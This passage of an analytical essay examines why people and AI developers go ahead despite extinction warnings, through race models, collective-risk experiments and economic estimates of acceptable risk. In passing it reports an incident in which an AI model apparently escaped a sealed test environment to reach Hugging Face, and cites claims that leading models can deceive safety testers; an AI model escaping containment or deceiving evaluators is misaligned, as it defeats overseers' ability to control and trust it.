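If people fail to act because they misperceive the danger, clearer warnings or a visible near-miss should change their behaviour. If they like the gamble, neither should make much difference, because they already know the danger and accept it. If incentives are the problem, a near-miss would do little until somebody changed the penalties, for instance by making insurance compulsory.

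Wiggins expects more abstract probabilities to have little effect, but he thinks a long power cut or a serious data breach caused by AI could radically change how people see the risk. If such an event led the public and companies to accept costly limits on AI, that would be evidence against the view that people knowingly prefer the gamble.

The opposite result would be harder to interpret, because a small accident might reassure people, as small floods do, and a frightening one might overwhelm them. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman argues in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016) that people who can't bear their fear often go into denial, and that telling them how serious the danger is then pushes them deeper into it. Others believe the warning but see no point in acting, because they expect something to block any solution. Sandman's examples of such obstacles include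 international competition and "maybe just human nature". So the claim that humans are born risk-takers could discourage people from supporting restraint, even if it is false.

It is also easier to recognise a near-miss afterwards. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, there had been signs of trouble with the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Yudkowsky points out that preventing the disaster would have required attention to every warning sign that looked equally severe at the time, not only the O-rings. An AI company that receives dozens of worrying test results could likewise miss the important one without enjoying the risk or being unusually careless.

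### The objection that AI catastrophe is vivid

People sometimes overestimate rare dangers. Many are more afraid of flying than of driving, although driving kills far more people. Wiener himself acknowledged in his 2005 review that, according to research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others, people sometimes neglect routine risks and overstate rare, dreaded ones. Films such as *The Terminator* have vividly publicized AI catastrophe for decades. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, records two speakers who argue that popular culture has shaped the fear of AI. One conclusion it draws from their reasoning is that this fear isn't a rational assessment of the danger. On this view, we would expect the public to overestimate the risk, so its inaction needs another explanation.

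One reply is that fatal plane crashes, though rare, happen somewhere in the world every year, and people read about them in newspapers and remember them. Human extinction has never happened, and the films may not be a useful substitute for real cases. Wiener wrote that Hollywood makes asteroid strikes and similar disasters "seem silly to the public". Yudkowsky thinks that fiction does influence people's judgement, because they recall a film almost as if it were a historical case. But they may then recall the wrong case. Someone who pictures armed robots can see no resemblance in a chatbot and stop worrying.

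Sandman adds that people may exaggerate unlikely disasters, such as a pandemic that could kill millions, but when a danger seems barely possible, they round its probability down to zero.

These replies are plausible, but they make the theory flexible enough to explain both why people worry too much about plane crashes and why they worry too little about extinction. Nobody has shown exactly where too much worry gives way to too little. Wiener does make one prediction that polls can test. The public is often more worried than experts about familiar dangers, but he expects experts to be more worried than the public about rare catastrophes that nobody has experienced.

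Researchers can check people's estimates of deaths from homicide or diabetes against actual counts, but there is also no agreed figure for the risk of human extinction against which to measure the public's error. Sandman describes a 2016 report in The Atlantic that put the average person's chance of dying in a human extinction at over five times the chance of dying in a car accident. The comparison relied on a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which a British government review of climate economics had only assumed for its model. The organisation behind the comparison published a correction. Someone who ignores a warning of a 10% chance of extinction from AI may be numb to the danger, or may have considered the warning carefully and decided that it is wrong.

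## The argument from collective action

People can also believe a warning, dislike the gamble and still take part in it, because they would lose a lot and achieve little by stopping alone. A group of cautious, well-informed developers can therefore take a risk that each developer would reject if it could decide for all of them.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, reports that many students who grasp the argument that AI poses an extinction risk first ask, "Why are we still building this?" The usual answer is that if we don't, somebody else will. The strength of this answer depends on what each developer stands to gain and lose, and on how much its own restraint would reduce the danger.

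### Three obstacles to a ban

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive advanced AI. In one, a ban stops research that would make AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. They see three obstacles to such a ban.

One obstacle to collective action is that people don't agree that AI is an existential threat. Cappelen and his co-authors quote a 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei said that industries had submitted to the state in the world wars because they understood there was an emergency. In AI, he said, "we don't have clear and present danger", only a line on a graph that a few people believe in.

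Another is the temptation of powerful AI, which has many commercial uses and which engineers want to build for its own sake. This temptation may grow, because people who have built AI into their work and economies will find it harder to refuse the next version.

The last obstacle is the race to build very capable AI. Even if every government and company thought this AI was too risky, they might still fail to ban it. A developer that builds it could earn vast rewards, while everyone shares the risk. If one developer stops, its rivals go on creating risk.

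These obstacles correspond to the last three steps at which a warning can fail: belief, the wish for action, and action. The curiosity that Oppenheimer and Hinton described is a form of temptation, so the risk-taking argument and the race argument can both be true. Cappelen and colleagues write that a ban requires decision-makers to be convinced that AI is extremely dangerous, to think the risks outweigh the benefits, and to be able to coordinate. A warning mainly helps with the first condition.

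Cappelen and colleagues set a very high standard for a ban, however. It must protect humanity for thousands of years, so it has to be an equilibrium, meaning that no party would gain by abandoning it on its own. It also needs a clear boundary, and a ban on anything beyond current systems would have a fuzzy one. A ban on all machine learning would be clearer, and a ban on programming languages clearer still, but each would forbid far more that people find useful. A ten-year pause would fail this standard but might still give safety researchers the time they needed.

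### A race between two developers

An example with invented numbers shows how the race works. Two developers each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 5. If only one races, there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, and if no catastrophe happens, the racer gets 12 and the other gets 0. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and if no catastrophe happens, each gets 6. If a catastrophe happens, each developer loses *L*, in the same units.

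One developer's average payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | −0.05*L* |
| Race | 0.95 × 12 − 0.05*L* = 11.4 − 0.05*L* | 0.9 × 6 − 0.1*L* = 5.4 − 0.1*L* |

If the rival holds back, racing is better when 11.4 − 0.05*L* is more than 5, that is, when *L* is below 128. If the rival races, racing is better when 5.4 − 0.1*L* is more than −0.05*L*, that is, when *L* is below 108.

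If *L* is below 108, then, racing is each developer's best choice whatever the other does. With *L* at 50, both race and get 0.4 each on average, although they would have got 5 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers know the odds exactly, neither enjoys the risk, and both would sign an agreement that bound them to hold back.

If *L* is above 128, holding back is each developer's best choice whatever the other does. With *L* at 200, a developer that races against a cautious rival gets 1.4 instead of 5, and one that joins a rival's race gets −14.6 instead of −10. Neither developer needs a treaty or trust in the other to hold back. If *L* is between 108 and 128, each would race only if the other held back, so in the stable outcome one races and the other holds back.

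A warning that developers believe can therefore change the game's payoffs. Developers who think the worst outcome is a scandal and bankruptcy might put *L* at 50. If a warning convinces them that they and their families would die, they might put it at 200 and stop. Selfish developers race only if they doubt the danger, disagree about it, or expect a limited loss.

Even a little doubt about the warning can greatly raise the value of *L* needed to make developers hold back. If both developers think the chances of catastrophe are 0.5% and 1%, a tenth of what the warning states, racing is their best choice until *L* reaches 1,188, and *L* must exceed 1,388 before holding back is best whatever the rival does.

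When developers disagree about a warning, one doubter is enough to start a race. Suppose *L* is 200, and one developer accepts the warning while the other thinks the risk is a tenth as large as it says. The doubter races, and the believer holds back because joining in would make things worse. The world then faces a 5% chance of catastrophe that only the doubter was willing to accept. The unilateralist's curse works in much the same way.

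A loss of 108 is nine times the 12 that a lone winner gets. Most people would presumably count their own death as worse than that, but a company's shareholders can lose only their shares. Neither developer's calculation includes bystanders, who would share the catastrophe without any chance of winning the 12.

### Whether AI is an arms race

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, argued in Time in May 2023 that AI need not be an arms race. In a classic arms race, a side can in theory always get ahead and win. With AI, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", in which case rushing can be the losing move. This corresponds to the case in the two-developer example where *L* is above 128.

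Grace also says the answer depends on how much slower work improves safety, how much one party's precautions protect everyone, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, how much the danger rises when more parties speed up, and how others respond. The example uses made-up numbers for most of these. Nobody knows the real ones, so her argument shows only that AI might not be a race.

She prefers to picture a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person thinks that the ice may break if he sprints, that Bob might sprint, and that he himself could do it more carefully than Bob.

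This reasoning is more dangerous than plain selfishness. Suppose that a rival racing alone would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that a developer believes it could reduce this to 8% by joining in, because it is more careful and might win. Racing now gives it 0.92 × 6 − 0.08*L*, and holding back gives it −0.1*L*. Racing is better by

5.52 + 0.02*L*

A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has more reason to race if it expects a worse catastrophe. If the rival thinks the same of itself, both race, though they can't both be right. A warning that convinces such developers of the danger without changing their opinions of themselves would encourage them to race.

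Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, returns to the difference between what people do and what is in their interest. She imagines champions playing chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their play doesn't turn the event into a chess tournament. Similarly, if rival cities are hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates, that doesn't make it wise to drag in the biggest one. She objects to using the word "race" to justify moving fast despite great harm to other people, or to justify giving up on coordination because rivals supposedly can't be influenced.

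If developers are wrong about their own interests in this way, misjudged risk explains part of the race. They could persuade one another to stop by talking about the danger, without anyone having to enforce a treaty.

### When the size of the danger drops out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about warnings. A small change to the two-developer example shows how. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% once one developer races, and a second racer adds nothing to it. If the rival races, holding back gives −0.1*L* and racing gives 5.4 − 0.1*L*. The expected loss is the same either way, so racing is better by 5.4 however large *L* is.

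In Tan's own model, players decide when to deploy AGI, the first to deploy takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hits everyone alike. The size of the catastrophe does not affect when they deploy. Tan calls the conditions under which rational players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". A bigger catastrophe enlarges this region, because players behave the same way but expect a loss in more cases. Tan predicts that even accidents short of extinction would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. He recommends making the deployer liable for harm, or having the winner share the prize.

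The disagreement between Tan and Grace depends on whether one developer's restraint makes anyone safer. It doesn't if a rival is certain to build the same system just as soon and just as carelessly. But rivals respond to each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, holding back does reduce the danger.

Even where the loss cancels, two developers who start out holding back may continue to do so. With a 10% risk from a single racer, racing against a cautious rival gives 10.8 − 0.1*L*, which is less than the 5 each gets from holding back together once *L* is above 58. Each then has reason to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the contest for superintelligence a trust dilemma for a similar reason. They argue that states which care most about survival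 should prefer cooperation, since a race would make both great-power war and loss of control more likely.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, also examines when cooperation can last. According to Tan, they found that cooperation becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference between their result and his to timing, because their players choose before a race has begun and his are already in one. If he is right, a warning does the most good early, before each side assumes the other will race.

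*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad the loss would have to be. In its model, two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it as safe as possible. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. The paper measures the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

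For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, at the lowest level of technological uncertainty they plot, their formulas give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of a safe win | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Races whatever the other does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Pauses even if the other races |

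A state benefits from pausing even if its rival races, because it still has an 18% chance of winning, and the outcome is safe if it wins. Its pause cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. Racing is worth less when winning is worth less. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the two dividing lines fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

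It isn't excessive to count extinction as nine times as bad as victory is good. By these formulas, a government that believed the 15% figure and cared that much about survival would pause alone, so a government that races presumably doubts the figure or expects to survive the worst. That is a strong claim to base on a simple model, in which states choose only once and act like single persons, whereas real leaders face elections and may care more about the next four years. Two of the paper's authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

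### How much safety a racing team gives up

Developers can also race with more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this choice, in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

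Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. A team thinking of trimming its safety by a tiny amount has two effects to weigh. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. On the other hand, it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and those wins are now slightly more likely to end in disaster. The team stops trimming when the two effects balance:

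*s* × *e* ÷ *µ* = 1 ÷ *n*

so that

*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. A larger *µ* means more, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

The model has different formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* at 2, the chances of disaster are:

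| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about where teams stand increases the danger because it lets them see when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to take risks to stay ahead.

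There are exceptions. When skill and enmity are both low, it can be safer for each team to know every team's skill than to know only its own. More teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. With *µ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely beats four others.

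Nobody in this model is daring or misinformed, yet five hostile teams produce a disaster more often than not. But the model limits the loss from a disaster by scoring it at 0, so no team can fear a disaster more than losing to a hated rival. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption and so reach outcomes in which both sides stop. Armstrong and his co-authors recommend merging teams and building trust between them. They admit that keeping skills secret, which would help in most of their cases, could make that trust harder to build.

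Recent models add economics to the same trade-off. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts the balance towards speed and raises the risk of doom. Above a critical market size, firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them.

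*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. They risk a disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits, only while their technology is ahead of safety research. The firms are more likely to pace themselves when safety research is faster, the danger is more severe or they are more patient. Tan's argument would suggest that a more severe danger has the opposite effect. The results differ perhaps because firms that can slow down at any time can also go back to being careful. Even so, when risk rises in proportion to the gap between the firms' technology and safety research, racing remains a possible equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. Better safety research alone may therefore not end a race in which each firm expects the other to keep racing.

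### People who play the race for money

All of these models assume players who calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed real people. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved the company one step forward, and unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and paid more straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

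The company in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, but a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the task. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the company had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Before the race, each player chose among gambles as a measure of risk preference.

That measure did not predict who played unsafe, and players did not behave differently when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%. The best predictor was the rival's last move. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also chose unsafe more often than those who were ahead, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

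These results favour the race explanation over a taste for gambling, but not decisively. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test the effects of risk level and risk preference, and they found the effect of the rival's moves only when they explored the data afterwards. Every player had a rival, so we can't tell from the experiment how much less risk people would have taken alone. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

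Two other findings fit the race explanation less well. Players who began with an unsafe choice tended to make more of them later, which could reflect a lasting disposition that the gambles did not measure. Many also played unsafe even when it could bring a 90% chance of losing everything. In the researchers' simplified version of the game, the only stable strategy at that level of risk is to start safe and then copy the rival. Some players evidently took more risk than the competition required, either because they were bolder or because they miscalculated.

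### Warnings that cannot say where the danger begins

Experiments on climate change more closely resemble a shared catastrophe. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes one in which Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, and they knew the odds in advance.

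A fair share was €20 each. Paying it, if everyone else did, left a player with €20 for certain. Paying nothing and missing the target left the player, on average, with

- €4 at a 90% risk (0.1 × €40)
- €20 at a 50% risk (0.5 × €40)
- €36 at a 10% risk (0.9 × €40)

When the risk was 10%, the group did better financially by ignoring the danger, so its failure to pay does not show that it was reckless. At 90%, each player could expect five times as much from success as from paying nothing and failing, but only about half the groups reached the target. People did respond to the danger, since they paid more when the risk was higher. But *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that most groups missed the target by a small margin, which is the worst way to fail because the players had already given up much of their money.

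Everyone in these groups knew how much the group needed to contribute, but Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when people don't. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they put 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05. The students first announced how much they would contribute, but these announcements weren't binding. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150. Others knew only a range, and a computerised wheel picked the threshold from it after they had contributed.

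| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sudden collapse between the second and third rows. If the range is *R* chips wide, one more expensive chip lowers the chance of the loss by 1/*R*, which is worth €15/*R* to the player who buys it. The chip costs that player €0.95, after the €0.05 it pays back. Buying it is therefore worthwhile only if

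*R* < 15 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 15.8

A range of 10 is below this line, and a range of 20 is above it. Even at the widest range, the group would have gained by contributing enough, but individual players no longer gained by contributing.

Uncertainty about the size of a loss matters much less than uncertainty about the threshold that triggers it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports that cooperation survived when players didn't know how large the loss would be, but collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was.

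Warnings about AI resemble the widest range because they don't specify which future system could be fatal. A developer can reasonably think that its next model probably isn't the fatal one, and all developers can think so about each new model until one of them is wrong. Making the warnings more precise might not help until they are very precise. Even when the range was narrowed from 100 chips to 20, every group suffered the loss. Better tests for dangerous abilities might similarly lead to little restraint for years and then, quite suddenly, to a great deal.

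The same formula also gives a reason for hope, because the dividing line rises with the size of the loss. If each student had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would have been at about 158 chips, and in theory even the groups with the widest range could have cooperated. Extinction is a far greater loss than €150, so selfish people might heed even a vague warning of it, provided they feel the loss at roughly its full size. The experiment with the drowning birds suggests that many people won't feel it that strongly.

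A vague warning also seems better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews such experiments, reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, everyone's chips were added together, so a generous player could make up for one who gave little. AI differs in an important way, because one developer's restraint can't undo a dangerous system that another has already released. This makes voluntary restraint harder for AI developers than it was for the students. However, a government would have far fewer parties to police than it would with greenhouse gases.

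When the threshold for a natural catastrophe is too uncertain to frighten people, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties that people impose on each other, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. A government could do the same for AI by limiting, for instance, the computing power used to train a model and punishing anyone who exceeds the limit. The limit might be in the wrong place, but everyone would know where it was, and a developer would have to weigh a penalty that was certain instead of a small share of an unknown risk.

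## The view that going ahead is a reasonable choice

Some writers think that going ahead with AI is a reasonable choice, not a failure caused by appetite for risk, misjudgement or rivalry. They either doubt the warnings, or accept that AI is dangerous but think the benefits justify the risk.

### Doubts about the warnings

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger gave their warnings in good faith, but complains that journalists hardly questioned them. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had hacked its way out of a test. Ball says he could have made up that story himself, with no inside knowledge. He calls Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "plucked out of thin air". Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel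 prize does not impress him either, since Hinton also makes claims about AI and consciousness that dismay cognitive scientists. He is just as sceptical of Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

Ball reads the OpenAI incident differently from Coxon. The model was supposed to stay in a sealed environment, but it reached the data platform Hugging Face, and many reports said it had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Staff could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. On this account, the company was careless, and talk of rogue machines shifts the blame away from it. That seems fair about the blame, but it isn't very reassuring, because the same carelessness with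 a more capable model could do far more harm.

Ball wants urgent legislation against AI's present harms, such as fraud and political deepfakes, and he worries that talk of extinction distracts from them. In Prospect, he adds that the industry benefits from a story in which technical progress is practically a law of nature. Companies that don't want rules can use the claim that humans are born risk-takers in a similar way, to argue that rules are futile.

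However, his objection to Hubinger's number does not show that the risk is low. If nobody can say where 10% came from, the real risk may be much lower or much higher. Ball says the real counter-argument concerns how the industry frames the issue, not the probabilities. But a government deciding whether to allow a new system has to judge how likely a disaster is, even if it never writes down a figure.

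Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) mainly doubts that the danger is near. It accepts that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous if developers specified its goals badly, but argues that even general intelligence was still remote. It reasons that exponential growth can't continue forever in a finite system, and that bigger training runs were already bringing smaller gains. In a survey it cites, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The commentary also found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. It concludes that policymakers had plenty of time and should spend most of it on more urgent harms.

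The point about research is now out of date. By late 2026 AI wrote most of the leading companies' code and did a growing share of their research. This matters because Brookings offered only conditional reassurance, and warned that developing general intelligence would be extremely risky without progress on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Someone who found the whole argument convincing in 2025 should be more worried now. But a minister who set aside the risk of extinction in 2025 for these reasons did not do so because they liked taking risks.

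### Expecting to solve the problem in time

A real, unsolved problem is also not necessarily a reason to stop. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, gives the example of electric cars. Suppose no battery can yet power a car for 600 kilometres on one charge, but designers know roughly how to build one that can. A city can then sensibly plan its charging stations on the assumption that they will succeed. By contrast, nobody has any idea how to travel back in time and fetch a live Tyrannosaurus, so it would be odd to start building cages for one.

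The philosopher Agar compares controlling a superintelligence to improving a battery, and he expects the solution to come from progress in AI itself. If he is right, delaying AI would also delay the solution. He grants that people could probably do little about a superintelligence that set out to exterminate humanity, but he argues that this doesn't show AI research is likely to produce one.

Agar's reason is that the ability to act in the world comes in degrees. In 2011 IBM's computer Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it couldn't plan a trip there. Agar expects the first machines with goals of their own to be similarly clumsy, so that people notice bad behaviour and correct it while it is still harmless. For example, a machine for cancer research might form the goal of giving people cancer.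 To succeed, it would have to understand how people would react if it suddenly recommended tobacco and sunbeds. Programmers could rewrite its code, whereas parents can't reprogram a badly behaved teenager. As the machines improve, they could also keep one another in check.

This argument assumes that machines will be bad at deception for as long as they are bad at everything else. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that a safety test is trustworthy only if the model isn't deceiving the testers, and whether it is deceiving them is one of the things they need to find out. He cites experiments suggesting that leading models were already close to being able to deceive testers. Correcting a model is also harder than Agar supposed, because training stores a modern model's behaviour in billions of numbers, so a programmer can't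 find a faulty line of code to fix.

Agar admits that some risk of extinction would remain, and compares accepting it to going for a morning jog. A run temporarily raises the chance of a heart attack, but for most healthy people the benefits are worth it. His most detailed example of a benefit from AI is a system that would search vast amounts of data for patterns in how cancers respond to treatment. Such a system wouldn't need goals of its own, so a society could build it without also building autonomous agents. Jogging also differs from building AI in that the jogger risks only her own life.

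### How much risk the benefits could justify

Judging whether the benefits are worth the risk requires a way to compare prosperity with survival. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) starts from what people already pay to reduce their risk of death. In the United States, these choices imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000, or about six times the average annual consumption of around $40,000.

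A simplified illustration shows what follows. Let extinction be worth 0 and life at present be worth 6. If AI goes well, it multiplies everyone's consumption by ten. If it goes badly, everyone dies. Write *p* for the chance of extinction and *u* for the value of life after a success. Going ahead breaks even when

(1 − *p*) × *u* = 6

so that

*p* = 1 − 6 ÷ *u*

The value of *u* depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, called logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of life. Above 1, there is a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. With *c* for consumption as a multiple of today's, the three standard cases are:

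| Coefficient | Value of life | Value at ten times today's consumption | Break-even risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln *c* | 6 + 2.30 = 8.30 | 1 − 6 ÷ 8.30 ≈ 28% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/*c* | 7 − 0.1 = 6.9 | 1 − 6 ÷ 6.9 ≈ 13% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 6.5 − 0.005 = 6.495 | 1 − 6 ÷ 6.495 ≈ 8% |

All three people are risk-averse and would turn down an even chance of gaining or losing half their present consumption. Yet the least cautious would accept more than a one-in-four chance of human extinction. Someone neutral about risks to consumption would value life at 5 + *c*, or 15 after a success, and would accept up to a 60% chance of extinction. In this example, only a person who accepted more than 60% would have to be risk-seeking.

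The ceiling makes a big difference when the possible gains from AI are larger. Even if consumption became infinite, the person with a coefficient of 2 would accept only about a 14% risk of death, because life could never be worth more than 7. With logarithmic utility, a coefficient of 1, there is no ceiling, and any risk short of certain death would be acceptable. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that economists mostly work with coefficients above 1.

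His own first model adds a choice of how long to use AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as

1% × (value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption) is no more than 10%

People should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. This ratio starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, slowly with logarithmic utility and much faster with higher coefficients of risk aversion.

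| Coefficient | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop when the ratio reaches 5. The ratio is already 6, so they shouldn't use AI at all, whichever coefficient they have. Two people who disagree only about whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2% can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either being reckless or confused. Jones calls both probabilities "completely made up".

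In his second model, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, it either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and AI may also halve the death rate. The highest acceptable risks of extinction are:

| Coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
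|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For cautious people, longer lives matter far more than riches. A person with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 soon has little use for more consumption, but halving the death rate makes a success worth about a third more, even though the model gives later years less weight. For such people, the chance of a longer life can be worth risking death, so the case for taking a large risk depends mostly on medical advances.

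Other assumptions can reduce the acceptable risk to almost zero. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that with logarithmic utility, the highest extinction risk society should accept is between about 6% and 91%, depending on growth and on how much people discount the future. With a coefficient of 2, the limit falls to between one in 700,000 and one in 75,000. This is far below Jones's 4.9% because their formula puts the value of present life close to its maximum, so AI can add very little.

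The acceptable risk also depends on how rich someone is. In the simplified example with a coefficient of 2, someone who lives on half the average consumption values life at 5 now and at 6.8 after a success, and would accept a risk of 26%. Someone who already consumes ten times the average would go from 6.9 to 6.99 and accept only 1.3%. The head of an AI company is presumably closer to the second person. If he believes the risk is 10% or more, as Dario Amodei has said he does, his own extra consumption can't justify it under this calculation. He might be hoping for a longer life or thinking of poorer people, or he might be less risk-averse than most. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the few people who decide are less risk-averse, judging by their past success in business, but also mention competitive pressure.

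Nick Bostrom, whose warnings Agar was answering, has since made a bolder case for accepting risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it increases their life expectancy if

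(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *p* below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is not a recommendation, because the calculation only compares launching now with never launching, and it counts 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. When he allows for such caution and for progress in safety research, the best choice in his models is often to develop highly capable AI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment so that researchers can study the actual system.

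### Future people, consent and waiting

Bostrom's calculation and the simplified example count only people alive now. Häggström points out that a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. If one also counts the 10 quadrillion people who might live on Earth in future, by an older estimate of Bostrom's, the average rises to 10 billion. Häggström doesn't base his argument on the larger figure, partly because philosophers disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He also sees no need to argue about people a million years from now when AI might kill everyone by 2030.

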